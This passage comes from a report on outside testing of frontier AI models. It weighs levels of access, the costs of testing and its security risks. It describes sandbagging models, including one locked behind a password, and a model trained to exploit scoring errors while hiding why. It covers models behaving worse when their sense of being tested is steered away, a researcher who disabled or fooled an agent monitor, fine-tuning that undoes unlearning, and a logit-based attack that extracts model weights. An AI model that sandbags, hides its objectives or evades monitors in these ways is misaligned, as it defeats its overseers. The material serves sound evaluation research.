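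Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison with ordinary prompting in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of *unlearning* to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. This gave them 65 models, including one that others had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, of which five changed only the input and six tampered with the weights or activations.

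The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice biology questions that four of the models answered correctly. The original model scored 70 percent, and guessing would score about 25.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
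| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Most of the knowledge was still in the model after representation rerouting, though a tester limited to prompts could easily have concluded that the method had removed it. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, far too little to teach a model that much biology. The last method in the table held up better, but it left the model barely fluent.

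On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a secret input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models.

This helps testers support the claim that a model *cannot* do something, which is the kind of claim outside testing supports worst. If fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, a cleverer prompt probably won't either. However, the evidence is limited to one small family of models and to knowledge that multiple-choice questions can measure. Fine-tuning also overstates what customers of a closed model could get from it, since they usually can't retrain it freely. The result therefore includes a safety margin for those customers, but it reflects the actual risk if the weights are public or stolen, because whoever has them can fine-tune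 the model too.

### Reading activations

A *probe* is a small formula that looks for one property in a model's activations. The tester first collects activations from two contrasting situations, for example when the model plays an honest character and when it plays a dishonest one. The tester then fits a list of weights **w** and a constant b so that the score

s = **w** · **h** + b

is high for activations **h** from the dishonest case and low for the honest one. After that, the tester can score any new transcript. This takes access to the activations and a good set of examples. The difficulty is knowing whether the probe has picked up dishonesty or something that merely went along with it in the examples.

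Probes can find things that a model doesn't write. Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns activations into text on Claude Mythos Preview, and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent. Apollo Research reports that the rate of spoken awareness was 0.8 percent. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness.

The 6.5 percent means less if the method often gives false alarms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined false alarms in a related tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. It consists of two models. The first describes an activation **h** in English, and the second tries to rebuild **h** from the description alone. Training minimizes the squared difference between **h** and the rebuilt version, so the descriptions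 have to carry much of the information in **h**.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from running the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. The tool read 50 random points in each transcript, and a transcript was flagged as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts were flagged, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 26 percent for a well-known coding benchmark and under 1 percent for real conversations with customers. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

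Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), though critical of the method, accepts that these checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use.

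The percentages are much less reliable. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model had openly stated in writing, partly because the 50 points mostly missed the relevant passage. The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes that recur across several tokens, and using the awareness rates only to compare one test with another.

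### Steering

Steering changes the internal state that a probe measures. The tester (or the developer on the tester's behalf) computes **v**, the model's average activation on prompts that include a statement that a test is under way, minus its average activation on matched prompts without that statement. While the model runs, the software replaces each activation **h** with **h** + α**v**. A negative α weakens the model's representation of being in a test.

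Steering can help test whether a model would behave as well if it saw no sign of a test, even when it never mentions its suspicions. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misbehaviour increased. Apollo and AVERI argue that any company that steers its models in its own safety tests should give outside evaluators an equivalent interface. Testers could then steer the model without downloading the weights or seeing the activations.

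Steering also slightly damages the model. If α is too large, the model's output stops making sense, and **v** may carry other differences between the two sets of prompts. A careful tester therefore also steers with a random vector of the same size. If behaviour gets just as bad with the random vector, the cause is probably the disturbance rather than the loss of suspicion.

### Gradient-based search

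A tester can use gradients to search for harmful inputs. The tester picks a forbidden reply and measures how unlikely the model is to give it as L = −log P(reply | input). The tester then uses the gradient of L with respect to the input to find promising token swaps, tries them, keeps the best one, and repeats.

This is useful for showing how a determined attacker with a copy of the weights could break a model, but less useful for finding hidden knowledge. Two of the five input attacks that Che and colleagues tried were gradient-guided, yet the best of the five raised the rerouted model's score by only two points. On this evidence, a fine-tuning interface is the better choice for a tester who can have either that or gradients for prompt search.

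### Five models, two of them hiding something

These methods look good when the people using them already know the answer, but the UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested them with people who didn't. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. A blue team of about the same size had to identify the sandbagging models.

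The red team made one sandbagger, Cedar, by training a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless a password came first. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models, read transcripts and run probes, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of the models it suspected, Yew, was a copy of the small model it was using as a trusted reference, padded out to look larger.

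The blue team did have better evidence from its deception probes, which gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tasks. But the double negatives had set off the probes on other models, and the team couldn't establish what the probes were measuring. It had enough access to cast doubt on Cedar, but it mostly ignored the probes because it didn't trust them enough.

In the second phase the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune. It trained models on a single correct answer from a test and looked for a jump in the score. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's stated confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 percent. Even so, the team got only two of the five right. It ran out of time before fine-tuning Yew or trying Oak on the hacking challenges. The red and blue teams later found that training Oak on one example from those challenges would have raised its score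 by 35 points.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Baobab, a harmless model that wasn't sandbagging, improved by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions after fine-tuning, which made it look as if it had been. Such a false alarm hardly affects testers who only want to know how dangerous a model could be, because they should use the score after training anyway, but it is a serious problem for anyone accusing a developer's model of deceiving its testers.

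The game had only one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, which is too few to give reliable success rates. The red team also trained models directly to underperform, which may make the underperformance easier to undo than sandbagging that a model developed on its own.

### Internals or training data?

An audit with "full access" can succeed because of what the auditors saw inside the model or because of what they read about its training. Researchers have separated the two by planting a fault in one model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training. The model was trained on invented documents about a made-up research paper that listed 52 such errors, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate in them. It learned to act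 on 47 of them and to conceal why.

Four teams with different access looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in this kind of audit had depended crucially on access to the training data. Earlier tools for reading activations had mostly helped find the incriminating documents.

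Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran the audit again with AI agents as the auditors, and varied what the agents could access. Without the training data, agents found the root cause 12 to 15 percent of the time if they had a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3 percent of the time if they didn't, even with other tools for reading activations. So the gain here came from the internals, though most of the audits still failed. The autoencoder helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a single cause, but didn't help them find significantly more of the behaviours.

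When the agents could search the early training data, which contained the documents about the made-up paper, a simple text search did well and the autoencoder added nothing. But even the right records are of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know where to look. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the early part, because they expected the problem to lie in the later stages of training and spent their time looking there.

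Sometimes an auditor needs access to both a model's activations and its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had inferred from thin evidence that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. An outsider with access only to the activations could have guessed the cause but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

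### When better questions beat internal tools

Four teams and one planted fault are a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger one, a benchmark of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

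| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples in which the model writes the *user's* message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. None of these set-ups needs access to the model's internals. They do need controls that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so the developer has to switch those on, but doing so reveals far less than sharing activations would.

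For example, one model gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

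Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Steering towards honesty did the most damage, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time following these up. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

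Part of the problem was the auditing agent. Useful evidence often appeared in a tool's output, but the agent ignored or misread it. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help. The results are therefore a better guide to what internal tools do for an unskilled auditor than to the most those tools could do.

### Planted faults and natural ones

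Nearly all of this evidence comes from models in which researchers planted faults. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how easily internal tools can interpret such a model depends strongly on how researchers trained it. So a tool may do well because of how they planted the fault.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at faults that nobody had planted. They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an agent pick out unexpected behaviour and look for its cause by changing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described what a short piece of code did and got it wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

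Karvonen and colleagues then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Sometimes Opus saw only the transcript, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. They didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and the result stayed the same after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better ways to use them.

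Their explanation is that a planted fault often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of a natural fault is usually visible in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part of the prompt matters. The tools nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder explicitly linked the two for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect.

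This is strong evidence against paying for activations to explain behaviour that a tester can already reproduce. The tester can answer the question directly by changing the prompt and running the model again, which costs one or two dollars per investigation and needs only black-box access. The evidence is weaker for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, because no change to the prompt can cleanly isolate that suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, so the study isn't evidence against steering.

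Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found similarly mixed results. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer things such as the native language of an essay's author. It did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the activations contained information that it could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the essay alone. A tester of a small model can therefore often use a stronger model instead of internal access. A tester of the world's strongest model does not have that option, so the case for internal access is strongest at the frontier.

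They also found that training an autoencoder for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks even as its reconstructions improve. An outside team would need time and known answers to check against to notice this.

### People who can use it

White-box access is of little use without people who can use it, and few people can. Sheshadri and colleagues switched to AI auditors partly because human auditors are hard to get and can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Anthropic says trained researchers must carefully interpret the results of its older tools for reading activations. Tools that produce plain English are easier to interpret, but someone still has to judge which sentences are false.

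A sponsor who can afford only one specialist for two weeks will usually learn more from a fine-tuning interface and a good supply of prompts than from the full weights. Before requesting activations, it makes sense to ask who will analyse them and whether that team has found a hidden fault in a model it had never seen.

### The least access that answers the question

| Question | Least access likely to answer it | What can still go wrong |
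|---|---|---|
| What sets off this behaviour, which we can reproduce? | Black-box: change the prompt and run it again | One change may alter several things at once |
| Did the model refuse, or was it unable? | Black-box, with the raw chain of thought and a reduced-safeguard model | The model may quietly hold back |
| Does written suspicion of a test change what the model does? | Permission to edit the chain of thought | Unwritten suspicion remains |
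| How often does the model give this rare reply? | Grey-box: token probabilities and prefilling | Other wordings may do the same harm |
| Does the model have knowledge or abilities that it isn't showing? | Grey-box: fine-tuning through an interface | Honest models may improve too |
| Does the model suspect a test without writing so? | Activations from tests and, for comparison, from real use | The rates are only good for comparisons |
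| Would the model behave worse if it suspected nothing? | Steering through an interface | Steering can disturb other behaviour |
| Which small change to the input would do the most damage? | White-box: gradients | The search may miss a worse change |
| Did something in training cause this behaviour? | Searchable training data; activations can suggest where to look | Auditors may search the wrong part |
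| Does the model contain a deliberately hidden trigger? | No access guarantees an answer; white-box access with training data gives the best chance | A skilled saboteur may leave nothing to find |
| Would the company notice if its model misbehaved? | Outside-the-box information: monitoring records, incident reports and staff | Access to the weights doesn't help |

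## Add up what full access costs

Some of the access in the table above is cheap. A developer that already offers its model through a software interface can probably show a tester the raw chain of thought, or allow prefilling, without much extra work. Full access costs far more because people have to prepare it, supervise it and spend months using it. Several organisations share the bill:

| Cost | Who usually bears it |
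|---|---|
| Running the model | The developer if it gives testers free use, otherwise the tester |
| Building the tests | The tester |
| Evaluators' salaries | The tester's donors, taxpayers or paying clients |
| Engineers and liaison staff | The developer |
| Secure rooms and devices | Both sides |
| Legal negotiation | Both sides |
| Delay to a release | The developer and its customers |

Good public figures exist for the first three. Developers publish little about the rest, so any total rests partly on guesses.

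### Running the model

The best-documented costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. Testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

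Testing the most expensive models costs much more. A single pass through GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left out one test of Claude Opus 4.1 because its expected cost was about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running one frontier model once through a set of programming tasks at over $2,200.

A single run also gives little evidence of reliability. Hugging Face cites an agent benchmark on which the success rate can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

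Spending more does not always buy a better result. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and scored 40 percent, while another cost $171 and scored 42 percent. A sponsor should therefore ask which combination the testers plan to use, and why, before agreeing to a compute budget.

In tests for dangerous abilities, though, a tester with a small budget can miss an ability that the system has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each hacking task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense came from running many tasks many times.

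Each run will cost more as tasks get longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimated how long a hacking task the best models can complete 80 percent of the time. The estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Work that takes a person a week takes an agent billions of tokens. AISI paid up to about $60 for 50 million tokens. At that rate, an attempt that uses a billion tokens would cost $1,200, and twenty such tasks with five attempts each would cost $120,000.

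AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written, so testers should use it there. On a health benchmark, extra compute did not help because every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### Building the tests

Writing a test can cost more than running it. The think tank IFP has estimated how much money the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need to do everything the government has asked of it. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, compared with $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring progress in AI.

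Recent experience casts doubt on IFP's expectation that many tests, once built, will last for years. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. METR was therefore building longer tasks, but by 2026 some of its hardest tasks were also becoming too easy for models.

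Hacking tests can add the cost of buying information about software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

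### Paying the evaluators

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee at CAISI, or about $350,000 a year with benefits, buildings and other overheads. Nonprofits may have to pay more. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a job advertisement from March 2026, offered a salary of $250,000 to $450,000. With overheads in the same proportion as IFP's, an employee paid the midpoint of that range would cost about $630,000 a year.

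The main testing bodies have very different amounts to spend:

- METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Nine months earlier it had said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.
- The UK institute, AISI, has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.
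- CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, by IFP's count, including part of a loan from another government fund. IFP estimates that it needs $26 million for a minimal version of its job and $84 million for all of it. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, list a requested increase from $11 million to $28 million for 2027.

These budgets also pay for research, standards and advice to governments, so only part of the money goes on testing any one model.

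### What the developer has to provide

Someone at the developer has to set up accounts, keep the model running, answer questions and find documents. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff with the right experience may not have time for this, and some companies may have no such staff. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation, as companies do in other industries.

They also list security measures that other industries use during inspections, such as document rooms on the company's premises, escorts for visitors, and accounts that expire automatically. The equipment is a one-off cost, but staff have to run these arrangements for every inspection.

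Evaluators also have security costs. METR (2026) described two incidents that year: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR investigated with outside consultants and believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, so it has to pay for protection that a tester of public products could do without.

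Lawyers then have to agree on what the testers may see, keep and publish. Charnock and colleagues expect shared standards to shorten these negotiations. One candidate is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The first agreement between two organisations will probably cost the most, since later ones can reuse its terms.

### The time testers get

The EU code's 20 business days equal four working weeks. The table shows how much time testers of some prominent models received, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from public documents, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it.

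| Model and release date | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (OpenAI says 15 days) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
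| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these periods reached 20 business days, and neither did the later tests of Claude Opus 5.5 by METR and GPT-6 Astra by Apollo. GPT-5 came closest. METR first received a version of it four weeks before release, but public documents don't show whether the access lasted until the release.

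The list covers only tests whose length somebody disclosed, so they may not be typical. Chinese companies barely appear in it, for example. Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that an outside evaluator had received more than three weeks of continuous access to its model. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous abilities before release.

When the testing window is short, testers may produce no result. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

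In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and soon hit its usage limit. They also said that tests of hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build because the tests needed so much computing power.

These problems make each other worse. Suppose a tester wants 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens each, and the connection allows 2 million tokens a minute (an invented figure). The runs will take 17 days. If three testers share the connection equally, the same runs will take 52 days, and a bigger computing budget won't speed them up. Raising the limit would use some of the developer's computing capacity but hardly any staff time. Zhipu said it had set no limit, while OpenAI said it gave testers a higher limit than ordinary customers.

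### A worked budget

Suppose a developer gives six evaluators full access for four months, which is 24 person-months of work. Two of the developer's own staff support them full-time. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- **Evaluators** cost $350,000 a year each, IFP's figure, or about $29,200 a month.
- **The developer's staff** cost $600,000 a year each, or $50,000 a month. This is a guess that allows for higher pay at AI companies.
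- **Compute** has three parts. The evaluators try 100 hacking tasks ten times each on four versions of the model, at $10 a run ($40,000). They make five attempts at each of 20 week-long tasks, at $1,200 an attempt ($120,000). For work on the model's internals they use 32 specialised chips day and night for 60 days, at Hugging Face's price of $2.50 an hour ($115,000).
- **Security** costs $150,000 for a secure room, six locked-down laptops, activity logs and an outside check of the arrangements. This is also a guess.
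- **Lawyers** for the two sides spend 100 hours in total at an assumed $800 an hour.

Full access is compared with a two-week black-box test by three evaluators, with one of the developer's employees helping them for half of that time. The evaluators run the 100 hacking tasks ten times each on two versions of the model. The test also includes $5,000 for security and 10 hours of legal work. The last column, for documentation, assumes that one employee spends a month writing up tests the developer has already run and that lawyers spend 20 hours checking the result.

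| Item | Full access, four months | Black-box test, two weeks | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | $700,000 | $44,000 | – |
| Developer's staff | $400,000 | $13,000 | $50,000 |
| Compute | $275,000 | $20,000 | – |
| Security | $150,000 | $5,000 | – |
| Legal work | $80,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,605,000** | **$90,000** | **$66,000** |

Full access costs about 18 times as much as the black-box test. Staff account for 69 percent of the total, and evaluators alone for 44 percent. At the $630,000 a year suggested by METR's advertisement, the evaluators would cost $1.26 million and the total would be nearly $2.2 million. In the original version, each side pays about $800,000 if the developer supplies the compute and the two sides split the security and legal costs.

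If the evaluators tried the week-long tasks on all four versions of the model instead of one, compute would rise to $635,000, almost as much as the evaluators cost. In IFP's budget for CAISI, by contrast, compute costs only 8 percent as much as staff and overheads. The difference depends mainly on how many very long tasks the testers run.

Useful access can cost much less than this. In early 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. At IFP's rate, the evaluators' time would have cost about $20,000 for the first exercise and $40,000 for the second. Each exercise was limited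 to a narrow question about one part of a company, and the evaluators found new weaknesses in both.

### The cost of a delay

The table leaves out the cost of delaying the release, which could be more than everything in it combined. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 million of profit a day, a two-day delay would cost more than the four months of testing. A delay of the EU code's 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, would cost up to $28 million. The loss would be smaller if customers bought later, and larger if they went to a competitor.

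A developer can avoid much of this by letting testers start on earlier checkpoints while its own staff finish the model. The testers would still need some time with the final version, in case it behaves differently. Alternatively, the developer can separate the assessment from releases, as four companies did for METR's study of their internal models in early 2026.

### Small change or a real barrier?

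Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million and calls evaluation a "rounding error" by comparison. Full access, at $1.6 million, would add 1.6 to 3.2 percent to that cost, which a company training such a model can afford. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits of wider access might outweigh the costs.

But money does not immediately produce evaluators. METR's $71 million would cover its half of the bill for 87 exercises like the one above. The 25 technical staff listed on its website, not counting its leadership, would need about seven years to carry out that many, even if they did nothing else. Putting six people into each of five companies at once would take 30. Higher salaries can attract people from elsewhere, including the developers, but new recruits still have to learn the work.

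Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on a test of reproducing research papers, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. That may be too much for a university group or for a journalist who wants to check a company's claims.

The same applies to small developers. If a company spends $300,000 adapting an existing model to score loan applications, full access on the scale above would cost more than five times as much as the product. But such a system is much cheaper to run, and a couple of specialists could probably examine it in a few weeks.

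So a large developer that refuses full access because of the expense has a weak argument. It has a better argument if it cannot spare the right engineers or if no qualified team is free before the release.

### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, since it makes the product and profits from it. But the developer can also choose the evaluator, so an evaluator who depends on its fees has a reason to soften bad findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had paid private consultants in some instances, and that payment did not depend on what they found. Under such terms, evaluators don't risk losing the current fee by reporting bad findings, but they may still soften them in the hope of being hired again.

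METR takes no money from AI companies and accepts no donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR also accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies have provided free access and tokens. In the worked budget, free compute from the developer would be worth $275,000.

An evaluator can buy its own tokens for a public model, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased one. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this is part of the reason that testing windows are short, access is limited and tests are expensive. Independent funding can therefore cover the cost of testing, but it doesn't end the evaluator's dependence on the developer. OpenAI had the legal right to block some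 of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol even though it hadn't paid METR.

Taxes are the main alternative to fees and donations. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a draft bill released in the US Congress in June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. IFP suggests that other government agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, as the European AI Office already buys technical advice from METR. With public money, the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but governments can cut the funding. A government that wants its own AI industry to succeed also may not be a neutral sponsor.

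Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support CAISI's work. Pooling the money would weaken the link between what one developer pays and what evaluators report about it, but some link would remain if a few large AI companies supplied most of the funds.

Testers could also save money by sharing complete records of their runs. Hugging Face complains that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay to run the same tests on the same models because earlier testers published only a final score. With the full records, the next team could spend its budget on new questions.

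## Limit what access can leak

Security is a better reason than expense for a developer to refuse access. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, and the thief can fine-tune away the safety training. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train, and outside access adds a 1 percent chance of theft. The expected loss is $1 million in training costs alone, not far below the $1.6 million that four months of full access would cost. If the thief is a criminal group or a hostile government, other people may suffer too.

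In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protections. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

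Training methods can leak more easily than model weights, since a good idea may fit into a few sentences. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. By that estimate, a competitor eight months behind could train its next model with as little as half the computing power if it learned its rival's methods.

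Testers who study a developer's filters learn how to get past them, and if their notes leak, attackers can use them against the public product. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could also use a reduced-safeguard model directly, for example to help with a cyberattack. Anyone who stole the evaluator's login could do the same.

Developers can have reasons besides security to keep training data private. The data may contain personal information that privacy law protects, but Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy can also shield a developer from copyright claims or hide its mishandling of data.

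### Which access carries which risk

RUSI held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues used the discussions to rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of loss. The table gives some of their ratings; a dash means they gave none.

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
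|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

These are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of their examples come from outside AI model testing because companies disclose few incidents.

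Reading a model's internals is harder to make safe than changing them, because the tester may be able to take away what the developer most wants to protect. Tampering harms customers only if the altered model reaches them, and a developer can avoid most of that danger by letting testers fine-tune a separate copy and deleting it afterwards. Some still consider the ability to change internals the riskiest access overall.

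The framework also covers stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after a test ends. Both make every other risk worse, whatever the level of access. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend matching the protections to each test instead of restricting access for every test.

### What token probabilities give away

Even modest access can reveal something about a model's design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the size of one part of several OpenAI models using only outside access.

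In its last step, a language model takes a list of h numbers, **g**, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to get one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

**z** = W**g**

The number h, the model's *hidden width*, is much smaller than l. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, for example, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each output is a list of five logits, which the model makes by mixing the same two lists, the columns of W, in different amounts. After seeing two outputs that aren't multiples of each other, an observer can build every later output by mixing those two. The outputs have *rank* 2, which is also the hidden width.

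The same method works for a large model. The attacker collects more than h outputs and puts them as columns in a matrix Q = WH, where H contains the corresponding lists **g**. The rank of Q can't exceed h, and in practice it nearly always equals h. Rounding errors distort the outputs slightly, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the *singular values*, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. Carlini and colleagues estimated the width to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

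The outputs also reveal W itself, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

Commercial interfaces didn't show all the logits. They gave log probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens, but they also let customers raise the logits of chosen tokens by a known amount. Carlini and colleagues used this control to bring other tokens into view a few at a time, then subtracted the amount they had added. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on models available in January 2024:

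| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
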